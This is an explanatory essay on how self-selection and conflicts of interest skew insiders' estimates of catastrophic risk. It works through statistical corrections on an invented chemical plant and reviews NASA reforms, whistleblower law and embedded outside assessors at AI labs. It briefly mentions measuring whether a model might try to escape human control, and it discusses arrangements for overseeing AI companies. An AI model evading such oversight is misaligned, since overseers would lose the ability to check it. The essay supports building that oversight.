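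A precise number can hide the lack of an argument. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent found no such estimate in the Los Alamos analysis, which gave physical reasons why the atmosphere would not ignite. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the figure up. The figure sounds more scientific than the analysis, but readers can check only the analysis. Similarly, a board can't check a company's published probability if the company keeps its tests confidential.

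### People who study catastrophe

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Risk researchers also choose their work, and people who think catastrophe is likely have more reason to choose it. In the earlier joining model, the people who refused to build the technology put the risk at 22% on average, compared with 4% for those who joined. If the refusers became risk researchers, a board that consulted both groups would hear very different estimates from experts who had seen the same evidence.

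The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows how hard it can be to settle such a disagreement. Over four months, 169 experts and superforecasters earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, a difference of about a factor of eight in the odds. The organizers had hoped that the two groups would converge, but *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't.

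By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI. On average, experts had given a 24.6% chance to the results that AI achieved on four tests, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. One of those results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

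This counts in the experts' favor, but less than four independent results would, because all four depended on how fast AI would improve. Anyone who was wrong about that was likely to be wrong about all of them. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in green technology, where the experts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress quickly.

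Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between someone's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of the risk of extinction. Faster progress gives anyone who had counted on slow progress a reason to raise their estimate, but it doesn't show what very capable AI would do, which was most of what the two groups disagreed about. By the summer of 2026, the superforecasters in the Institute's newer panel gave a major AI disaster a higher probability than the panel's experts did, though that question was about far smaller harms than extinction.

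In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks that worried communities filter arguments as well as people. He observes that a small, clever group has spent years developing the case that AI could destroy humanity, and that no group has put the same effort into the case against. People who find the argument absurd move on to other things, so the strongest objections may never get written. A newcomer who fairly weighs everything in print would then come away too worried.

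Suppose there are ten good arguments that AI is dangerous and ten equally good ones that it isn't, each worth 0.3 in log-odds. If people have found nine of the arguments for danger and four of those against, an honest reader will shift by 1.5 in log-odds toward danger, when all twenty together would justify no shift. Someone who started at 2% would end up at about 8%. The same arithmetic applies inside a company that pays fifty engineers to show that its product is safe and two to show that it isn't.

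Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning about concepts as vague as "general intelligence," because small flaws in each link can add up. He finds it suspicious that people often become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the believers live. He still put his own estimate of doom at around 10%, and was arguing against people who said 80% or more.

Readers of his post disagreed about how much of this to accept. One replied that plenty of people have looked for arguments against the danger, though less thoroughly, and that after years of debate few important ones can remain undiscovered. This reader also thought that social pressure in the wider world pushes people to dismiss the danger, since the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction. Another had already discounted the worried experts' views for the reasons Sempere gives, and had ended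 up near 5%. A third asked why so many people settle on 5% when the uncertainty is large enough to allow 1 in 1,000, and suspected that they just use the figure to mean "can't rule it out."

The claim that few arguments remain undiscovered is hard to assess from inside the debate, since people on both sides would feel they had heard everything. A board could test it by paying several capable people who have never worked on AI risk to spend six months building the best case that the danger is small, and several others to build the best case that it is large. If the first group finds serious objections the specialists have never answered, Sempere is right about the filter. If it finds only objections they answered years ago, the board has less reason to discount the specialists' worry.

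## Adjusting an insider estimate: a worked example

Suppose a company wants a license for a new kind of chemical plant, and a regulator asks the people involved for the probability that a leak will force the neighboring town to evacuate during the plant's first 20 years. The regulator will refuse the license if it thinks the probability is above 10%. All the figures for this plant are invented.

The regulator has estimates from three groups, each with a different gap in its data. At the company's pilot plant, 200 current and 50 former workers answered. Nobody has ever left the small design team, but many engineers refused to join it. At the contractor that will build the plant, 40% of the staff didn't answer.

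### Reweighting: adding back the people who left

The pilot plant's current workers put the risk at 4% on average, and the former workers put it at 15%. Weighting each group by its size gives the average for everyone who has worked there:

(200 × 4% + 50 × 15%)/250 = 6.2%

Combining the same two figures in log-odds gives 5.3%, because that scale gives less weight to high answers. The choice between median and mean can matter much more. In 2023, the AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their mean was 16.2%.

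The calculation also assumes that all the former workers answered. Suppose only ten did, because they left angry and wanted someone to listen. Their estimates average 35%, while the 40 who stayed silent would have averaged 10%. If the regulator treats the ten as representative of all 50, it gets 10.2% and refuses the license. Pooling the 210 answers would have given 5.5%, which is much closer to the correct 6.2%.

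Reweighting works only if the people who answered resemble those in the same category who didn't. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) states this assumption. The researchers knew the field, publications, citations, academic age and previous AI use of everyone they had contacted, so they could give more weight to respondents from groups that seldom replied. The regulator could do the same with each former worker's team, seniority and leaving date, but that information wouldn't show who left angry.

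It could also follow up with the people who didn't answer, though this often fails. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey about when human-level AI would arrive. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire." The researchers picked 28 non-respondents at random, pressed them by personal email and got three more answers. None of the three was unusually skeptical, but that is weak evidence of what the other 25 thought.

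### Modeling the selection

The designers' estimates center on 2%. The designers have no former colleagues whose estimates could be added, and the engineers who refused to join haven't given any, so the regulator has to use a model to calculate the effect of selection.

*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) set out the standard method and applied it to women's employment. Researchers could see wages only for women who had jobs, and those women might differ from the rest in unmeasured ways. Researchers using the method first estimate each woman's chance of having a job from data on all the women, such as whether they have children. From that chance they calculate how far the unmeasured influences on her wage probably differ from the average, and they add the result to the wage equation as a variable.

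That extra variable has the same form as the correction in the earlier joining model. To use it for the designers, the regulator makes three assumptions:

1. Qualified engineers' estimates, in log-odds, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2.
2. The half with the lower estimates joined, and the other half refused. The company's record of job offers suggests this share, though it misses anyone who never applied.
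3. Working on the design lowered every designer's log-odds by 0.5 without giving them any real evidence. This figure is a guess, roughly three times the shift in the debating experiment.

Under the first two assumptions, selective joining lowered the average by 1.2 × 0.798, or 0.96. An estimate of 2% is −3.89 in log-odds, so the regulator adds the two corrections like this:

−3.89 + 0.96 = −2.93, or about 5.0%

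−2.93 + 0.50 = −2.43, or about 8.1%

The adjusted estimate is four times the designers' own, and it depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Share of qualified engineers who joined | Job had no effect | Job lowered log-odds by 0.5 | Job lowered log-odds by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 8.1% | 13% |
| 10% | 14% | 22% | 31% |

The result also depends on how much the engineers' opinions vary. If the standard deviation were 0.6 instead of 1.2, the 8.1% would fall to 5.2%. If it stayed at 1.2 but the engineers differed as much in the risk they would accept as in their beliefs, the 8.1% would fall to about 6%.

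Heckman's method uses data on the people who weren't selected. The regulator has none, so it had to assume the share who joined and the way they sorted themselves. Even with good data, the method can give badly wrong results if opinions don't follow the assumed distribution. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Charles Manski (1988) wrote that the model "trades one set of assumptions for another" rather than solving the selection problem.

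### Counting the same people twice

The pilot plant's workers selected themselves twice, once by joining and again by staying. Suppose 500 people were qualified to work there, 250 joined, and the 50 most worried of them later left. In the joining model, adjusting from the 200 current workers to all 250 who joined adds 0.20 to the log-odds, and adjusting from those 250 to the full 500 adds another 0.96, so the correct total adjustment is 1.16.

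A regulator that compares current workers directly with all 500 qualified people gets the whole 1.16 in one step. If it then adds 0.20 for the 50 people who left, it counts them twice, once as people who never joined and once as people who quit, and inflates the odds by about a fifth.

The order of the corrections can also matter. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* advises researchers who correct one bias at a time to start with the one that occurred last, and to try other orders if they are unsure. For the pilot plant, that means correcting for missing answers first, then departures, then the job's effect on beliefs, and finally joining.

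If the regulator left out the job's effect, it would combine the current and former workers' estimates to get 6.2%, then add 0.96 to the log-odds for joining, which gives about 15%. If it instead adjusted only the current workers' estimate for joining and then averaged in the former workers' 15%, it would get about 11%. That is too low because the former workers had also chosen to join.

Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, recommend correcting all the biases in one model. Examining each bias alone can mislead, because biases can be related or can push an estimate in opposite directions. This is sound advice, but a joint model needs even more assumptions, and the regulator can barely defend the ones it has already made.

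The British government guards against similar double counting when it corrects optimistic cost estimates. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) takes an unusual engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million and adds 66% for optimism. The planners then find a specific risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. They cut the allowance for optimism from £66 million to £36 million, because it had already covered that risk.

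### Bounding: allowing for any answer

At the contractor, the 60% of staff who answered put the risk at 5% on average. The regulator can avoid guessing what the others think by working out the most extreme possibilities. If all of them would have said 0%, the average for the whole staff is 0.6 × 5%, or 3%. If all of them would have said 100%, it is 3% + 40%, or 43%. In general, if a share r of the group answers and averages m, the full average lies between

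r × m and r × m + (1 − r)

The gap between the two limits equals the share who didn't answer, whatever the others said. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often so wide. Manski revived the idea and applied it to a study of homeless people in Minneapolis, where researchers could find only 64 of 106 men six months after first interviewing them. Twenty-one of those 64 had homes, so the share of all 106 with homes was between 20% and 59%, depending on how many of the 42 missing men had homes.

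Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain that, except in special cases, getting a single figure from a survey with missing answers requires assumptions that nobody can test, while bounds don't. Bounds are safe but rarely useful. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 15% of the researchers contacted took the 2023 survey that produced the mean of 16.2%. The bounds on the mean for everyone contacted are 2.4% and 87.4%. The survey team looked for signs of response bias and found none that would change the results much, but the bounds don't reflect that evidence.

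The regulator can narrow the range by adding an assumption it is willing to defend. If it assumes the contractor's silent staff would average between 1% and 20%, the full average lies between 3.4% and 11%. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, do this with an election poll in which about 1.4% of the voters called responded. With no assumption about the rest, the estimate of Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Assuming his support among nonrespondents was between 30% and 70% reduced the margin to 19.7 points.

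Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds as the best single estimate when nothing is known about the people who didn't answer. That may suit a close election, but it makes little sense for a rare disaster. At the contractor, the midpoint is 23%, and it would still be 20% if everyone who answered had said the risk was zero.

Bounds are more useful when few answers are missing. If only ten of the pilot plant's 50 former workers reply, and their estimates average 35%, the average for everyone who has worked there is between 4.6% and 20.6%. The current workers' average of 4% would be too low for the whole group even if all 40 workers who didn't reply thought there was no risk.

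### What the insiders have learned

The main objection to these adjustments is that they recover only people's opinions. The original pool of engineers could have been wrong about the risk, and the people who joined have learned things since. A worker who quit three years ago might not know that the company has replaced the valve she worried about. The regulator should therefore show former workers the new evidence and ask them again. If their average estimate falls from 15% to 6%, the average for everyone who has worked at the pilot plant falls from 6.2% to 4.4%.

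Adjusting the insiders' current estimate, as the regulator did for the designers, preserves some of what they have learned. Suppose that, as in the joining model, the pool put a risk at 10% and the joiners put it at 4%. The joiners then run a test that should cut anyone's odds to a tenth, so their estimate falls to 0.4%. Going back to the pool's 10% would ignore the test result. Adding 0.96 to the log-odds of 0.4% gives 1.1%, which is what the pool would believe after seeing the test. The test lowers optimists' and pessimists' log-odds by the same amount, so the effect of selective joining remains.

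With enough evidence, though, the right correction is zero. Suppose the regulator asks how often a relief valve sticks, and the staff say 1% because they logged 100 failures in 10,000 openings. Engineers who refused to join might have expected 20%, but they would also say about 1% after reading the log, provided it was accurate and the valve would face the same conditions in the new plant. The staff are still self-selected and paid by the company, but adding 0.96 to the log-odds would raise their estimate to 2.6% for no good reason.

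This objection applies especially to the assumed 0.5 for the job's effect, because if the designers' estimates have fallen since they joined, part of the fall may be due to real learning.

Manski distinguishes between two problems that researchers often confuse. Some people's answers are missing, and researchers can't see how people would have turned out if they had made a different choice. Even a perfect survey of the engineers who refused to join would solve only the first problem, because it wouldn't show what they would think after three years on the design.

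The regulator can get a better estimate by hiring a few of those engineers, giving them full access to the designers' tests and paying them the same whatever they conclude. If their estimates fall to about 2%, the designers were probably just better informed. If they settle near 8%, the correction looks about right.

Using a track record, where one exists, can avoid much of this difficulty. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising projects, tells officials to base their corrections for optimism on how much past forecasts differed from actual results.

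### Reporting a range

*The Green Book* also advises officials to give a central estimate with a range around it and to explain the assumptions behind both. The regulator could write about the designers' estimate: "The team's own estimate is 2%. Our adjusted estimate is 8%, with a range from 2% to 13%. We assume that half of the qualified engineers joined, and that the job lowered their log-odds by 0.5, or by 1.0 at the top of the range. At the bottom of the range, we assume that the team's estimate needs no correction."

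Printing the raw 2% beside the range shows readers how much of the result came from the regulator rather than the designers, and lets anyone who rejects an assumption redo the calculation.

The regulator should then find what HM Treasury calls a switching value, the point at which a change in one assumption would change the decision. If half the engineers joined, the adjusted estimate reaches the 10% limit when the job's effect is 0.74. The regulator therefore only needs to know whether the effect is above or below 0.74. If it can't tell, it would do better to pay for more tests of the plant than to keep refining its model of the designers.

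## Safeguards that reduce the bias at its source

The regulator's corrections for the chemical plant depended on guesses about who joined and how the work changed them. A company can reduce the need for these guesses by changing how it produces its risk estimates, but the right change depends on the cause of the bias. For example, banning share ownership won't bring back the people who quit, and an anonymous survey won't stop managers from raising a limit each time the hardware exceeds it.

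### What NASA changed after each accident

After the Challenger disaster, NASA redesigned the booster joint with a third O-ring, heaters and a metal lip that kept the gap from opening. It also followed the Presidential Commission's advice to create a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. Shuttles flew again in September 1988, and no later shuttle was lost because of the joint.

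NASA's safety office did less good. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office could write policy but had no direct authority over the shuttle program's safety staff, who relied on the managers they were supposed to check for their funding. The program also granted waivers from its own technical requirements. During Columbia's last flight, safety staff attended meetings about the foam strike, but the board found them passive. Managers were meanwhile working toward a fixed launch date of February 19, 2004, for a key section of the International Space Station, and NASA had sent them a screensaver that counted down to it.

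The first reform fixed the part that had failed but left the power to accept anomalies with people who had a schedule to meet. The board therefore recommended a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would grant waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly, so program managers could no longer decide, as they had in October 2002, that a foam strike wasn't one. The board also wanted routine images of every shuttle in orbit, so engineers wouldn't have to prove they needed them.

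NASA adopted versions of both ideas. On the next flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off the tank. It missed the shuttle, but NASA stopped flying for almost a year. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the following launch because they were still worried about some of the foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight returned safely.

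Griffin at least heard the objection himself and took responsibility for rejecting it, whereas nobody had told Challenger's top launch officials that Thiokol objected. But he was also responsible for the schedule, and he argued that waiting would create more pressure later. NASA flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing a shuttle. Even at the earlier rate of 2 losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about 68%, so this record can't show how much the second reform helped.

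A limit fixed in advance also needs someone outside production to judge whether the technology has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company has room to continue. A firmer limit would name the test, the person who runs it and the score that counts as crossing, as well as the planned response.

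### Disclosing a conflict of interest

The most common safeguard against biased beliefs is for speakers to declare what they stand to gain. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which such disclosure made matters worse. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested values to them. Some advisers earned more if the participant guessed accurately, and others if the participant guessed high.

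When the advisers with a conflict of interest had to disclose it, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. Participants trusted the advice less but didn't discount it enough, and they earned less than participants who knew nothing about the conflict. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt free to after giving fair warning.

Disclosure worked better under some conditions in later experiments. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that people sometimes followed advice they distrusted because refusing would have seemed like an accusation. This pressure was weaker when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts were more likely to avoid them when they could. Sah's later work suggests that disclosure can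 also reduce bias where professional norms strongly favor putting the client first.

These experiments were short and mostly involved advisers who could knowingly shade their advice. An engineer who sincerely underestimates a risk can disclose only her shares. A board should still learn about the shares, preferably from company records rather than from her, and discuss her estimate without her present. Where possible, it should also get an estimate from someone who owns no shares.

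### Neutral forecasts, written objections and imagined failures

Some evidence suggests that people without a stake are less optimistic. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found in 1994 that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. Findings about late homework may not apply to reactor accidents, though, and a neutral forecaster usually knows less than the engineers. A company can reduce that disadvantage by giving the forecaster the engineers' test results, while withholding their estimate so that it doesn't influence the forecaster's own.

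Managers can ignore a neutral forecast as easily as any other warning. Barkett and colleagues point out that people at NASA and Boeing raised concerns through the proper channels, where managers overruled them. They recommend that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. They base this on case studies and haven't tested it. The written answers would also let a board score managers' decisions later. If managers rejected 40 objections and later tests supported 15 of them, the board would have a measure of how well those managers judge warnings.

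In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down why. In 1989 experiments by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave more reasons for an event when they were told it had definitely happened. Advocates often cite this work to say that premortems make people 30% better at identifying the causes of future outcomes, but the researchers didn't test whether the reasons were correct.

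Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. That helps if a team is overconfident, but it might also lower confidence in a good plan. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case is a better-tested alternative, and it nearly closed the gap between plaintiffs and defendants in the mock lawsuit.

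### Protecting people who speak up

Interviews with departing employees and anonymous staff surveys work only if people feel safe answering honestly. Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a team of ten, where a technical detail may identify the person who mentioned it. Since 1976, American aviation has handled this problem by having pilots and controllers report safety concerns to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has collected an enormous number of reports, but the total isn't a measure of how many accidents it has prevented.

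California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Companies also can't use contracts to prevent those reports, which limits non-disparagement terms like the ones OpenAI used. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem.

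The protection has large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who only trains models may not be covered. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. Other laws may help in some cases. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but a worrying model doesn't necessarily breach the Act.

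Legal protection often fails to preserve a whistleblower's career. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed fraud under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had been given significantly different duties. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Such rewards would be difficult to copy for AI, because there is no stolen money to recover when a warning prevents a catastrophe.

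### Outside assessors at AI companies

Companies can also let outsiders examine their work from inside. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders with this kind of access can examine that material and publish their conclusions.

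More access doesn't necessarily mean more public evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, was based on much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check it as physicists could check CERN's argument about black holes.

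OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although they will give their complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A public report could therefore look reassuring even if the most worrying results concerned a model that Transluce wasn't allowed to discuss publicly.

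Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

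Assessors' conversations with employees matter because staff often know about problems that never reach a formal report, as NASA staff did. NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that if an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

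The White House has obtained promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| Assessor | Who may publish | What the company may remove | Who pays |
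|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with no company veto | Material in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | METR's donors, though AI companies provide free use of models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No publication date among the December deadlines | Not set by those deadlines | Presumably the company that hires them |

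The companies have until January 31, a month after the auditors' deadline, to put minimum internal standards in place, so auditors may arrive before there is an agreed standard to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the problem goes deeper, because companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence itself to be public because standards can't develop from opaque judgments, but Anthropic's redactions show that companies are far from accepting this.

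### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects what they report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited polluted less.

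The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. It is still evidence against letting each AI company choose and pay its own auditor, which the White House plan appears to allow. An industry fund could collect fees from all six companies and assign the auditors.

METR is more financially independent. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, has written that it had not accepted payment from the leading AI companies for evaluations. METR also refuses donations from those companies' employees, but it accepts free use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, partly because that free use is worth a lot of money, METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. The last objection is the strongest, since a bank can't end its examiners' access. Barkett and colleagues want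 evaluators whose access doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, which would probably require legislation.

### Do embedded assessors adopt the host's outlook?

Anthropic has compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Research on banking gives reasons both to want supervisors nearby and to worry about them. In 1983 a regional office that supervised American savings and loan associations moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff left rather than move. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that examinations became less frequent and that the institutions the office oversaw took more risk than similar ones elsewhere. Their finding supports frequent inspection, but not necessarily stationing examiners inside banks permanently.

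The evidence that residents come to think like their hosts is mostly testimony. David Beim, a finance professor, interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 crisis and concluded that supervisors had been too deferential to banks. One person described seeing examiners captured within three weeks of starting. People explaining a disaster may remember more deference than there was. But something similar happened in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration had come to rely on decades of good relations with Boeing instead of independent checks, and its managers overruled their own engineers.

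METR's staff may share their hosts' outlook before they arrive. METR has acknowledged that some staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it recruits people who might otherwise work at those companies. At Anthropic, though, sharing the host's outlook could mean being very worried about AI. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, over the survey in February and over the early warning threshold.

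Rotation limits how long assessors have to grow close to their hosts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has long limited how many years a resident inspector can stay at one plant. Cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists among its protocols, address a different problem, which is that assessors who hope the company will hire them have a reason to please it.

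A board could test whether an embedded team's outlook has shifted by comparing its risk estimates with those of a second team that never works on site. Suppose both teams start by putting the risk of a defined disaster at 5%. Six months later, the embedded team says 2%, while the second team, which has read the same formal documents, says 4%. The embedded team's estimate has fallen about 0.7 further in log-odds. That team should then write down everything it saw that justified the difference and show it to the second team. If the second team's estimate also falls to about 2%, the embedded team had learned something. If it stays at 4%, the board should replace the embedded team and see whether the newcomers' estimate starts high and drifts down in the same way.
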